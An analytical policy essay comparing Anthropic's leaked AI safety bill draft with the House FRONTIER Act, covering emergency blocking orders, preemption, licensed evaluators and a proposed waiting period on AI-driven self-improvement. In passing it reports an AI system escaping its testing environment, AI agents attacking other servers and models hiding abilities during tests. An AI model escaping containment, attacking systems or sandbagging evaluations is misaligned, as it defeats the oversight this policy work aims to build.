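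Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technology to other countries. They can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export. Anthropic blocked both models for everyone, presumably because an online service cannot easily check every user's citizenship, though in principle Americans could have kept using them. LawAI concluded that the White House had abruptly created "a de facto licensing regime" for frontier AI.

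This was a much faster way to stop a model than the one in Anthropic's draft. Commerce did not have to get a judge's approval first or prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that applies to other agency decisions, so a company has little chance of overturning one quickly.

But it was poorly suited to the purpose. Controls on foreign users do not stop a company's American staff from running a model internally, which matters if the danger is a model that escapes or does unsupervised research. A ban without public reasons also leaves other developers unsure what they must avoid. LawAI took the episode as evidence that federal legislation was urgent, whether or not the decision was wise.

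The executive can also pressure a company without restricting its models. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Axios reported, and the administration imposed a government-wide ban on the company. On 26 March a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the ban, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026). A company might change or withdraw a model to win back federal customers, even though losing them does not stop anyone else from using it. The injunction shows that courts can restrain this kind of pressure.

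### What the draft would close

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would bar every agency and official except Commerce from suspending a model. Hashim writes that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A Commerce petition to a federal court would then be almost the only legal way to block a model for that reason.

Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the bill "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. The draft would end states' ability to seek such orders and leave only a federal process, which would cover a narrow list of dangers and set a demanding test of imminence.

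The nerve gas example shows where he is right. Today a state attorney general could at least ask a judge to act. Under the draft, Commerce could not get a blocking order over a chemical weapon. If the draft defines catastrophic risk as broadly as California does, the state probably could not either. The draft would then take away state power over more dangers than the replacement federal power covers.

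Calvin's argument is weaker where a danger meets the draft's test. If the police find a group using a model to make a contagious virus, a federal judge would have a statute written for such cases, and the order would apply nationwide. A state judge applying nuisance law to a frontier model would have much less law to rely on. So the draft might well make an order easier to get in the clearest emergencies but harder to get in all the others.

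Under the state liability law that the draft preserves, the families of people killed in an attack could still sue the developer for money. But the clause on suspensions would apparently prevent a state court from ordering the developer to stop before the attack happened. It is unclear whether "courts" here includes federal courts that hear claims under state law.

In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino replied to the critics that the blocking power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, the government could still use export controls on another model, as Commerce did on Fable 5. The press descriptions of the clause mention no such exception, but they are short paraphrases. Commerce also runs those export controls itself, so a rule against action by other agencies would not affect them.

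But his reply creates a problem for Anthropic, because the requirement to persuade a judge is supposed to guard against abuse. If Commerce could use export controls instead, an administration that wanted to hurt a company could avoid the judge. The draft would slow down officials careful enough to use the new procedure and leave careless ones about as free to act as they are now.

| Way to stop a model | Today | Under the draft |
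|---|---|---|
| State lawsuit because of catastrophic risk | Possible under general law, but untested | Closed |
| A future state law allowing suspension for catastrophic risk | Open | Closed |
| State lawsuit over other harms, such as harm to children | Open | Open |
| Action by the Federal Trade Commission | Open for unfair or deceptive practices | Probably closed for catastrophic risk, unclear for other harms |
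| Export controls | Open, and used on Fable 5 | Open, according to Cimino |
| Refusal to buy from a company | Open, within limits set by courts | Probably open, because it suspends nothing |
| Commerce petition to a federal court | Does not exist | New |

The biggest loss may be the laws that states could have passed later. No state now has a tested way of suspending a frontier model, so preventing states from doing so would change little in October 2026. But California was studying a kill switch, and New York's legislature had already once passed a ban on dangerous releases. Comparing the draft with current law therefore understates what states would lose.

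### How the FRONTIER Act changed between June and July

Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said researchers, experts and civil society advocates had helped improve the text after the June discussion draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's introduction in July.

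The July bill keeps much of the June draft, including licensed evaluators, called independent verification organizations, and reviews at least every six months. It also keeps the daily fines and the same casualty and damage figures for a catastrophe. State attorneys general can still opt in to receive incident reports.

The preemption provision changed most. The June draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. The July text preempts state laws on only three subjects, all of which Anthropic's draft would also preempt. This spares some laws that the June draft would have overridden, such as California's law on training data, but the July preemption is permanent.

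The sponsors also shortened the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. They created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the evaluators, a job the June draft gave to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. And they left out the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could still report an incident to Commerce confidentially, but the bill has no rule against firing them for it.

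The most important addition seems to be the Secretary of Commerce's power to stop a model by emergency order. Roll Call's detailed account of the June draft describes no such power. That draft came out eight days before the government acted against Fable 5. The sponsors introduced the bill after that episode, and the emergency section looks like a response to it.

### Licensed evaluators

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed it. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI. Only these companies would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety measures were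 good enough.

To get a license, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The evaluator would lose its license if its methods became obsolete, or if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected and had not warned of the problem.

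This would answer much of Bullock's objection to Anthropic's draft. A lenient evaluator might still win customers, but it would risk losing all of them at once. The Under Secretary could also order a repeat assessment to "reproduce or validate" an evaluator's findings, much as Duflo's team sent people to repeat pollution measurements in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose its evaluator, which is the main weakness.

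The bill would also weaken one incentive for evaluators to be careful. A licensed evaluator would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, even if it had been severely careless, unless someone could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may attract more firms to a young profession, but a careless firm would risk little beyond losing its license.

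The standard the evaluators would apply is looser than it first appears. A developer's protections are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how large and how likely each is. Suppose that in one year a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and have a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so an evaluator that compared only expected values could approve the model. Many people would object to running that risk every year. Still, Anthropic's draft has no general standard.

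The House system would also be slow to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. If the first evaluator able to take a client got its license on 1 October, developers would have until 1 October 2028 to hire one, 21 months after enactment. The first report might not arrive for another six months. Anthropic's June framework allowed six months for hiring an evaluator. That is an advantage if the company's draft keeps the deadline and there are good evaluators to hire.

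### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too immediate.

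The first order would be provisional, need only a preliminary determination of the danger, and end after 45 days at most. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

The House bill's test is easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's draft, although both bills use the same figures for deaths and damage. The House bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". That wording favors the broader reading of "imminent", under which the government would not have to know of anyone planning an attack. The bill's list of dangers is also longer and much like California's, so it would cover the nerve gas example.

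The earlier example of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon shows how much faster this procedure could be. In that example, the evaluator's tests revealed the danger on 5 June, and a judge blocked the model on 4 August. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the danger was imminent, even if it had not finished its assessment. If it reached that conclusion on 5 June, it would have to tell the Secretary by 8 June, and the Secretary could stop the model on 9 June.

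The company could then ask Commerce for a hearing within ten days, and the department would have 30 days to decide. But an officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing, so Commerce would be reviewing its own order. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until a final one replaced it, which might not happen until 24 July. For a model earning $25 billion a year, 45 days offline would cost about $3.1 billion in revenue, and the bill provides no compensation if the order was a mistake.

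Under the House procedure, a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's draft would send cases to a court in the same city, and according to Rijo, its first suspension would also last 45 days. But the judge would rule before the suspension began and would not defer to Commerce. In the bioweapon example, Anthropic's procedure leaves the public exposed to a dangerous model for 60 days, while the House procedure could leave a company without its model for 45 days before a judge considered whether Commerce had made a mistake.

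The House bill has some protections against abuse. The Secretary would have to describe how the company could get the order lifted, send a copy to Congress within three days, and withdraw it once the danger had passed. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. An order could also be narrow, such as one that switches off only a model's help with biology. These rules would be a clear improvement on the way the government handled Fable 5.

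A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. For the $25 billion model, $10 million is about 15 percent of a day's revenue, so the company might choose to pay. The bill therefore adds up to ten years in prison for people who willfully violate an order, a penalty executives are much less likely to accept.

### The FRONTIER Act would bind the President

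Critics complained that Anthropic's draft would make one procedure the only way to stop a model. The House bill has a similar clause that is more restrictive in one respect. Under that bill, emergency orders would be the "exclusive means" by which any part of the federal government, including the President, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other action taken on that ground.

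The clause would also bind Commerce. If the department used export controls mainly because it thought a model was about to enable a catastrophe, the controls would be unenforceable. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would leave export controls available. If the text matches his description, the federal government would have more ways to stop a model under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act.

The government might get around the House clause by giving another reason for its action, such as keeping a valuable technology away from foreign rivals, which is what export controls are for. Since the administration never publicly explained its action against Fable 5, a court would first have to determine why it acted. But the clause applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason, even if it isn't the only one, which should make a false explanation harder to sustain.

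The House clause does not restrict the states, though. Hashim pointed to this difference, and the bill's text supports him. A state law against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model is not a rule about disclosure, evaluation or incident reporting, so the preemption section does not obviously cover it. New York could pass its old ban again. A developer would argue that the ban conflicted with the federal system for emergency orders, and it might win, but New York could plausibly defend the ban, which it could hardly do under Anthropic's draft.

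### State enforcement and new rules

On the three subjects, the House bill restricts the states about as much as Anthropic's draft does. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill forbids only "new substantive obligations", so without that statement California might have argued that its existing law was not new.

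States would still have a role in enforcement, however. Any state attorney general who opted in could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules on disclosure and evaluation, and could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and an injunction to make the company comply. California could take a company to court over a misleading safety framework even if a federal administration friendly to the company ignored it.

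The FRONTIER Act would also let Commerce change the rules as AI changes. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, and could set minimum requirements for evaluations. In the earlier example of models that hide their abilities during tests, Commerce could require every evaluator to use the better method.

One odd exception is that Commerce could raise the size thresholds for the models and companies the bill covers, but could never lower them. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold because they usually let developers build a given model with less computing. If a dangerous model in 2029 needed only a tenth of the bill's 10²⁶ operations, which is the level where Anthropic's draft starts, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

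### The two bills side by side

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Which is stricter on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Draft |
| Companies that need a full safety evaluation | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Draft |
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a license, which they can lose | FRONTIER Act |
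| Frequency of evaluation | Every 180 days | At least every six months | About equal |
| Evaluator's warning of imminent danger | 72 hours after finishing the assessment | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion | FRONTIER Act |
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | FRONTIER Act |
| Dangers that justify stopping it | Biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks | Those, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and some crimes by models | FRONTIER Act |
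| Size of the danger | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The same | Equal |
| Fines | Amounts left blank | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | FRONTIER Act |
| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No protection in the bill | Draft |
| State suspension of models for catastrophic risk | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden | FRONTIER Act |
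| State enforcement of the federal rules | None known | Attorneys general can sue | FRONTIER Act |
| New federal safety standards | Commerce cannot set them | Commerce can set minimum requirements | FRONTIER Act |

Hashim prefers the draft on containment, but the House bill is stronger there than he suggests in one way. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the developer would have to report it within 72 hours. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, noted that in the week the bill was introduced, a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. The House bill would have required the developer to report that escape, while the incident list in Anthropic's June framework probably would have required a report only if the escape had injured someone.

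### How much weaker is it?

The draft's advantages would matter most for mid-sized companies. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI would take in $3 billion and spend $6 billion over three years, too little on both counts for the FRONTIER Act to require a licensed evaluator. Anthropic's draft would require an evaluation every 180 days. That would improve safety if the evaluations were good, but the draft does little to ensure that they would be.

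The lower thresholds make no difference for the largest developers, whose models are probably the most dangerous, because both bills cover these companies. The important questions for them are whether somebody competent examines their models and whether the government can act on what it learns. The FRONTIER Act is clearly stronger on both, and it could become even stronger without another act of Congress. "Much weaker" is a fair description of the draft for these companies, apart from its rules on security and whistleblowers.

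People who fear the government more than the models will see the draft's weakness as a protection, because a Secretary of Commerce who wanted to punish a company could use the House bill to take away its main product for 45 days by inventing a danger. But Congress could reduce that risk by adding the court check on provisional remedies that Anthropic suggested in June. If the Secretary's order lapsed after a week unless a judge upheld it, the cost of a mistaken order against the $25 billion model would fall from about $3.1 billion to less than $500 million.

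## Which parts did Anthropic say it would rewrite?

Anthropic promised to rewrite only the preemption language in its draft. Anthony Cimino offered further discussion of the power to block a model and the size of the danger required, but no new wording. No revised text had appeared by 7 December 2026, and by then Dario Amodei was not sure the company would write one.

Cimino posted his statement on X around 18 October. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive after years of being known as the lab that promoted safety. Cimino agreed that the draft could be improved, and he grouped the criticism under preemption, the blocking power, risk thresholds and updates. He gave no heading to the lack of standards for evaluators, which Stanciuc lists among the main complaints.

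### Preemption

In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino's firmest sentence was "We plan to update our discussion language on preemption". He gave no date. He said the update was meant to match the intentions of the Advanced AI Framework and to make the states' continuing role clearer in two areas: standards for independent evaluators and a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

He presented this as a clarification, and Anthropic also called the old wording "not precise enough". But the draft would override state laws on third-party evaluation even if it were worded more precisely. Anthropic would have to change the rule itself to let states set standards for evaluators.

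If it did, Massachusetts could require anyone who tests a model for bioweapon risk to employ biologists. It is less clear whether the state could also require an evaluation every four months, as its Senate proposal would. A developer could argue that the frequency of evaluations is a duty on the developer rather than a standard for evaluators.

Under Cimino's promise about shutdowns, a state could require a developer to build and test a reliable way to switch off its models, which was the subject of California's "kill switch" study. The promise does not cover the clause that would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so states might still be unable to order a developer to use the switch.

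Quartz reported that the framework allowed preemption only alongside federal rules as rigorous as its own. The draft's rules are weaker, so new preemption wording alone would not match the framework. Anthropic would have to strengthen the rules or give up most of the preemption.

### The blocking power

Cimino accepted that, for the power to block, "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used" when it is needed. He also said courts should apply a meaningful standard and that he looked forward to continuing the dialogue. He said he had seen people argue that the draft's bar was too high, but he did not say so himself.

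Cimino said the company wants Commerce to be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", supported by an evaluator's assessment. This test is much easier to meet than the draft's because it doesn't mention an imminent danger or a list of three threats. It would cover a model that would help anyone make a nerve agent, which the draft's test excludes. If Anthropic rewrote the clause to match Cimino's description, it would answer most of the objections to the draft's test.

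Amodei's later remarks make it unlikely that Anthropic would rewrite the bill to give the government a blanket power to block models. In a post on X in early December, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) prints in Chinese translation, he defended making the government go through a uniform procedure, such as a court case. He argued that an agency tends to be more rigorous when it must justify its decisions to a court. With a blanket power, he said, it never has to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving things too easily, even though such a power sounds stricter.

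Whether he is right depends on which decisions the agency has to justify. If no company could release a model without a permit, having to defend every permit in court would make the agency stricter. Under Anthropic's draft, a company needs no permit, and Commerce has to justify itself only when it wants to stop a model. That could make it reluctant to act, as happened with the Environmental Protection Agency, which all but stopped using the power at issue in the asbestos case after losing in court.

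Amodei's concern about sloppy agencies is still reasonable, but written findings and later court review, as in the FRONTIER Act, would address it without requiring a judge's approval in advance.

### Risk thresholds

Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible. This implies lowering the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, though he didn't propose new figures.

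Lower thresholds would help in some cases. With a $100 million threshold, Commerce could seek an order over an imminent cyberattack that would do $300 million of damage, which the draft does not allow. But lower thresholds would not add chemical weapons to the list of dangers. They also would not help with an agent that has copied itself to rented servers but harmed nobody yet, because Commerce would still have to prove that a disaster was imminent. A company could therefore keep a promise to lower the thresholds without changing the hardest part of the test, which is proving imminence.

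### Later changes to the rules

Cimino's last heading was updates. The October coverage does not mention any promise to let Commerce write new safety rules, the change that Nat Purser and other critics wanted.

Anthropic had favored such a power before. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as AI developed. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that even more aggressive regulation might become necessary, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. In all three industries, a federal agency writes the safety rules and can revise them without a new act of Congress.

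The promised change to preemption would solve a small part of this problem. If researchers found a better way to catch models that hide their abilities during tests, a state could require evaluators to use it. But a state could not change the legal test that a federal judge applies to a blocking order. Standards that vary between states would also weaken Anthropic's case for common federal rules, so it would make more sense for Commerce to set a minimum that states could add to.

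### Amodei's account of how the draft came about

In his December post, Amodei replied to an AI safety advocate who doubted that Anthropic would support strong legislation. Most of the post defends the company's record, but it also contains the fullest account of how the draft came about.

Amodei said several congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legal form. He told his staff to go ahead because he wanted to show the company was serious and not just posturing. He also thought that, for the first time, a federal AI law might do more than take power away from the states. Meanwhile, the policy team was working separately on the ideas in his September essay on pacing.

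He said Anthropic meant the text as one component that members of Congress could combine with others in their own bills. Anthropic never intended it to be a complete package, he said, or even the start of a conversation about what AI safety legislation in 2027 should look like as a whole.

Amodei conceded two mistakes and said he was ultimately responsible for them. He said Anthropic should not have made the language look like a finished bill, because people would read it as one if it leaked, and that the text was too broad on preemption. He had not read it himself, he said, because it was a quick, pragmatic effort and not a serious push to pass a law. For a serious push, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to lawmakers.

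Some evidence supports this account. The draft left the fine amounts blank, which is normal in unfinished work, and Cimino had called the text "discussion language" in October, well before Amodei's explanation.

Anthropic's first response to the leak is harder to reconcile with that. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Politico, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The spokesperson may have meant the policies and not the exact wording. Still, a member of Congress reading that would have thought the company wanted something close to this text to become law.

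Amodei's two mistakes also do not include the most important gap, which is that the draft left out the framework's standards for evaluators. But he wrote that the text was supposed to follow the framework strictly, and that Anthropic advocates the same things in private that it publishes. If he had not read the draft, he may not have known about the omission in October, but he did not address it in December either.

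### The lesson he took from SB 1047

Amodei traces his approach to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He concluded that Governor Gavin Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. All of the large companies detested it, and Anthropic was not yet a large company. AI safety advocates were enthusiastic about the bill and social media posts made it look likely to pass, but Amodei thought this picture had little to do with the real politics.

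Amodei says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He read the text repeatedly, asked other companies about their concerns and studied how laws in other industries had worked. He then sketched several alternative designs and wrote most of the letter in which Anthropic proposed amendments. He thinks an attempt to soften the industry's opposition nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic sent a cautiously supportive letter anyway, and Amodei called the governor.

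Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Amodei believes advocates made things worse by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan cause, which helped build the coalition against regulation that shaped the next two years.

The history of SB 1047 supports only part of Amodei's argument. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, weakened it in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic's letter, but the governor still vetoed it. Compromise was therefore not enough, although it may have been necessary. SB 53, a milder bill from Wiener that became law a year later, is better evidence for Amodei. He says that Anthropic had written a stronger version, which fed into SB 53, and that the bill's authors then had to compromise to win over or neutralize at least one other large company. He adds that its passage made it possible to pursue stronger bills in other states, including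 Florida, Utah and Massachusetts.

Anthropic wanted changes to SB 1047 because it had doubts about the bill's merits as well as its political chances. In its letter, the company argued against enforcement before any harm had occurred and preferred to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. In September 2025 Amodei said of the bill to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that "we had mixed feelings about it".

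### Was a stronger federal bill achievable?

The prospects for a federal law looked poor in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, the day of the draft's last known edit, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. A modest proposal could have seemed the only kind with a chance.

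But the FRONTIER Act was already before the House, which shows that members of both parties would sponsor stricter terms than Anthropic's. This does not prove that a strong law could have passed, since introducing a bill is far easier than passing one. Still, a company that wanted the strongest achievable bill could have started from the FRONTIER Act and proposed improvements, such as faster court review of emergency orders.

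Anthropic's own influence also complicates the argument. Amodei's rule in 2024 was that a bill needed at least one large AI company to support it or stay neutral. Anthropic is now large enough to meet that condition itself. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report in which unnamed sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' bill on hold. If the sources are right, Anthropic was helping to decide what was achievable as well as adapting to it.

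After the election, Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strong law is still far from certain. But Anthropic wrote its draft for the Congress of September 2026, which makes it a poor guide to what the next Congress might pass.

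### Commercial interest or fear of the government

Critics doubt that politics explains the draft. Hashim wrote that it reads like Anthropic's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Mowshowitz made the same charge about the blocking clause. Hashim's other explanation was that the company feared the administration.

The draft would suit a company that sells frontier models. Such a company could hire an undemanding evaluator and would face no state regulators on the three subjects the bill covers. But Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money, such as the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months, which The Information described. The draft's low computing and revenue thresholds are ambiguous evidence, since they widen the law's reach but also put more of the burden on Anthropic's smaller rivals.

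The preemption clause is especially hard to explain as a simple wish for less regulation, because Anthropic had worked hard against preemption the year before. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would stop states from regulating AI. The lobbying irritated the White House. That history fits Amodei's account of a hasty drafting error better than it fits a long-held plan to get rid of state laws.

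Anthropic had good reason to fear the federal government. In early 2026, its contract talks with the Pentagon collapsed over terms Anthropic apparently considered too open-ended. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours and accepted language allowing "any lawful use" of its models. The supply chain designation and the export controls on Fable 5 followed. Amodei wrote in December that some parts of the government had been hostile to Anthropic partly because of its work on state laws.

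This fear of Washington would explain why the draft makes Commerce persuade a judge who doesn't have to defer to it. The idea could have come from the quarrel with the Pentagon, but not from the export controls, because Anthropic's framework had suggested court approval for every remedy two days before Commerce imposed them. The fear doesn't explain the preemption clause well, though, because that clause would take enforcement away from the states and leave it with Commerce, the department behind those controls.

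No single motive accounts for the whole draft. The court requirement looks deliberate, since Amodei still defends it after two months of criticism and protection from arbitrary shutdowns serves the company's commercial interests as well as its political ones. The breadth of the preemption clause may well have been a mistake. Haste or self-interest could plausibly explain the missing evaluator standards, and the public evidence does not settle which. Anthropic's position on licensing in the FRONTIER Act would be better evidence of its motives than anything it says about October.

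Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic has biases. He asked critics not to dismiss its views automatically, because the company has learned from training and releasing models how a rule might work in practice, including the bad incentives it could create. That is a fair request, and critics could grant it more easily if Anthropic published its reasoning along with its proposed clauses.

### No revised text

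Seven weeks after Cimino's promise, Anthropic had not published a revised draft, and no news outlet had reported one. The company may have given congressional offices a new version privately, as it did with the first.

Amodei also wrote in his post that he was unsure whether Anthropic would draft new legislative language at all. He suggested that an informal framework, which lawmakers could draw on for their own bills, might be a better way to work with Congress. The company would support or seek to amend state and federal bills depending on how well they fit the principles in his 30 November essay, one of which is that federal law should serve mainly as a floor.

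That goes further on preemption than anything Cimino offered, but it is also harder to check. Anyone could compare a new clause with the old one, whereas Anthropic could say it supports a bill's principles while asking for amendments that weaken it. Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic had kept its word only if its requests for amendments were public.

| Clause | Criticism | What Anthropic promised | What had appeared by 7 December |
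|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption in general | Overrides too many state safety laws | To update the wording to match the June framework | No new text; Amodei conceded that the clause was too broad and now favors a federal floor |
| State standards for evaluators | States could not fill the gap in the federal rules | To make a state role clearer | No new text |
| State rules on a lab's ability to shut down a model | The draft could block a "kill switch" law | To make a state role clearer | No new text |
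| Blocking orders | Commerce would have to prove too much | Only further discussion | No new text; Amodei defended a procedure that runs through the courts |
| Risk thresholds | 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high | To discuss them again, with no figures | No new text |
| Later changes to the rules | Commerce could not tighten them | No reported promise of new powers for Commerce | No new text |
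| Federal standards for evaluators | Evaluators could certify themselves | No reported promise of a license or federal standards | No new text |

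## What do Anthropic's proposals of 30 November 2026 change?

Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines principles for a law but contains no revised bill text. The principles are much stricter than the October draft. Under them, the government could stop a model during training, states could usually add stricter rules of their own, and a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't settle who would decide to stop a model, or on what evidence.

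Amodei presents his five principles as the minimum that effective legislation should contain. According to Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, Amodei intends them for state and foreign laws as well as federal ones. Parekh adds that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

### Risk assessments before release

Under the first principle, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when it began training the model and again when it began using it internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The assessments would cover the company's security, its monitoring of the model, and the model's alignment (whether it does what its developer intends). The company would also have to tell the public about serious incidents involving the model. According to Parekh, it could share the sensitive details only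 with evaluators or regulators.

Anthropic's June framework would let a company use a powerful new model internally for months before publishing an assessment of it, and it is unknown whether the draft is stricter. Under the new principle, the company would have to assess the model when internal use began. The public might still wait months to read the assessment, because the passage Lifland quotes requires publication only of serious incidents.

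An assessment at the start of training is partly a forecast, because there is no finished model to test. The company can check whether a thief could reach the weights, and it can estimate the new model's abilities from those of smaller ones. If the forecast is wrong, the company can catch the error in the assessment before internal use.

Public disclosure of incidents would be a change, because the June framework exempted incident reports from public records laws. How useful it is would depend on which incidents count as serious. The framework's list would probably leave out an agent that broke into another company's servers but injured nobody. In September, Amodei took the attack by OpenAI's agents very seriously even though it hurt no one. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A definition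 that excluded such attacks would contradict his argument for slowing down.

### Licensed testers

The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organizations they license. Parekh reports that the tests would cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security.

The draft lets evaluators certify themselves, so requiring them to be licensed would address much of Charlie Bullock's objection to the bill. But a developer could still hire the most lenient licensed firm unless lawmakers also stopped developers from choosing their own evaluators.

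### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with roughly the access its employees have. Amodei would require every frontier company to admit them. They would judge whether the company's safety practices were good enough and check that it followed those practices. In September he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he also wanted them to report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.

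Under the draft, evaluators would assess a company only every 180 days, while embedded evaluators would be present whenever it launched a model. Embedded evaluators would also have less need to argue over which questions the company should answer, because they could examine much of the evidence themselves.

Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders would have struggled to measure that from system cards.

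Federal Reserve supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. In frontier AI, good access for evaluators would likewise help only if somebody acted on their findings, and that would depend on the government's power to stop a model.

### The waiting period

The fourth principle, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, has no known counterpart in the draft. Amodei treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. Anthropic has used its models for years for mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters training data. At the most extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen.

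He proposes a waiting period for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, to draw a line between the extremes. The company could not use the model to make future frontier models more capable until the period ended. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

Suppose a company finishes training model A on 1 March and immediately starts research for model B. Using model A cuts the research time from the 100 days it would take with the company's older models to 50 days. Training B takes another 60 days, so without a waiting period, the company finishes B on 19 June.

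With a 60-day wait, the staff use the older models until 30 April and complete 60 percent of the research. Model A then does the remaining 40 percent in 20 days, and the company finishes B on 19 July. The 60-day wait delays B by 30 days because the older models work at half A's speed.

If a new model does research *s* times as fast as the older ones, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the older models don't finish the research before the wait ends. The delay is therefore longer if the new model is a bigger improvement.

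| Waiting period | Company finishes B, if A doubles the speed of research | Delay | Delay if A speeds up research tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 June | None | None |
| 14 days | 26 June | 7 days | About 13 days |
| 60 days | 19 July | 30 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 3 August | 45 days | 81 days |

This is a good feature of the proposal because the burden on a company is small when each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and large when a new model would suddenly make research much faster, which is the situation Amodei fears.

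The word "significantly" could become a loophole, though. A company could train four models, each 5 percent better than the one before by some measure, and argue that none was a significant advance. The fourth would be about 22 percent better than the model the company started with. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

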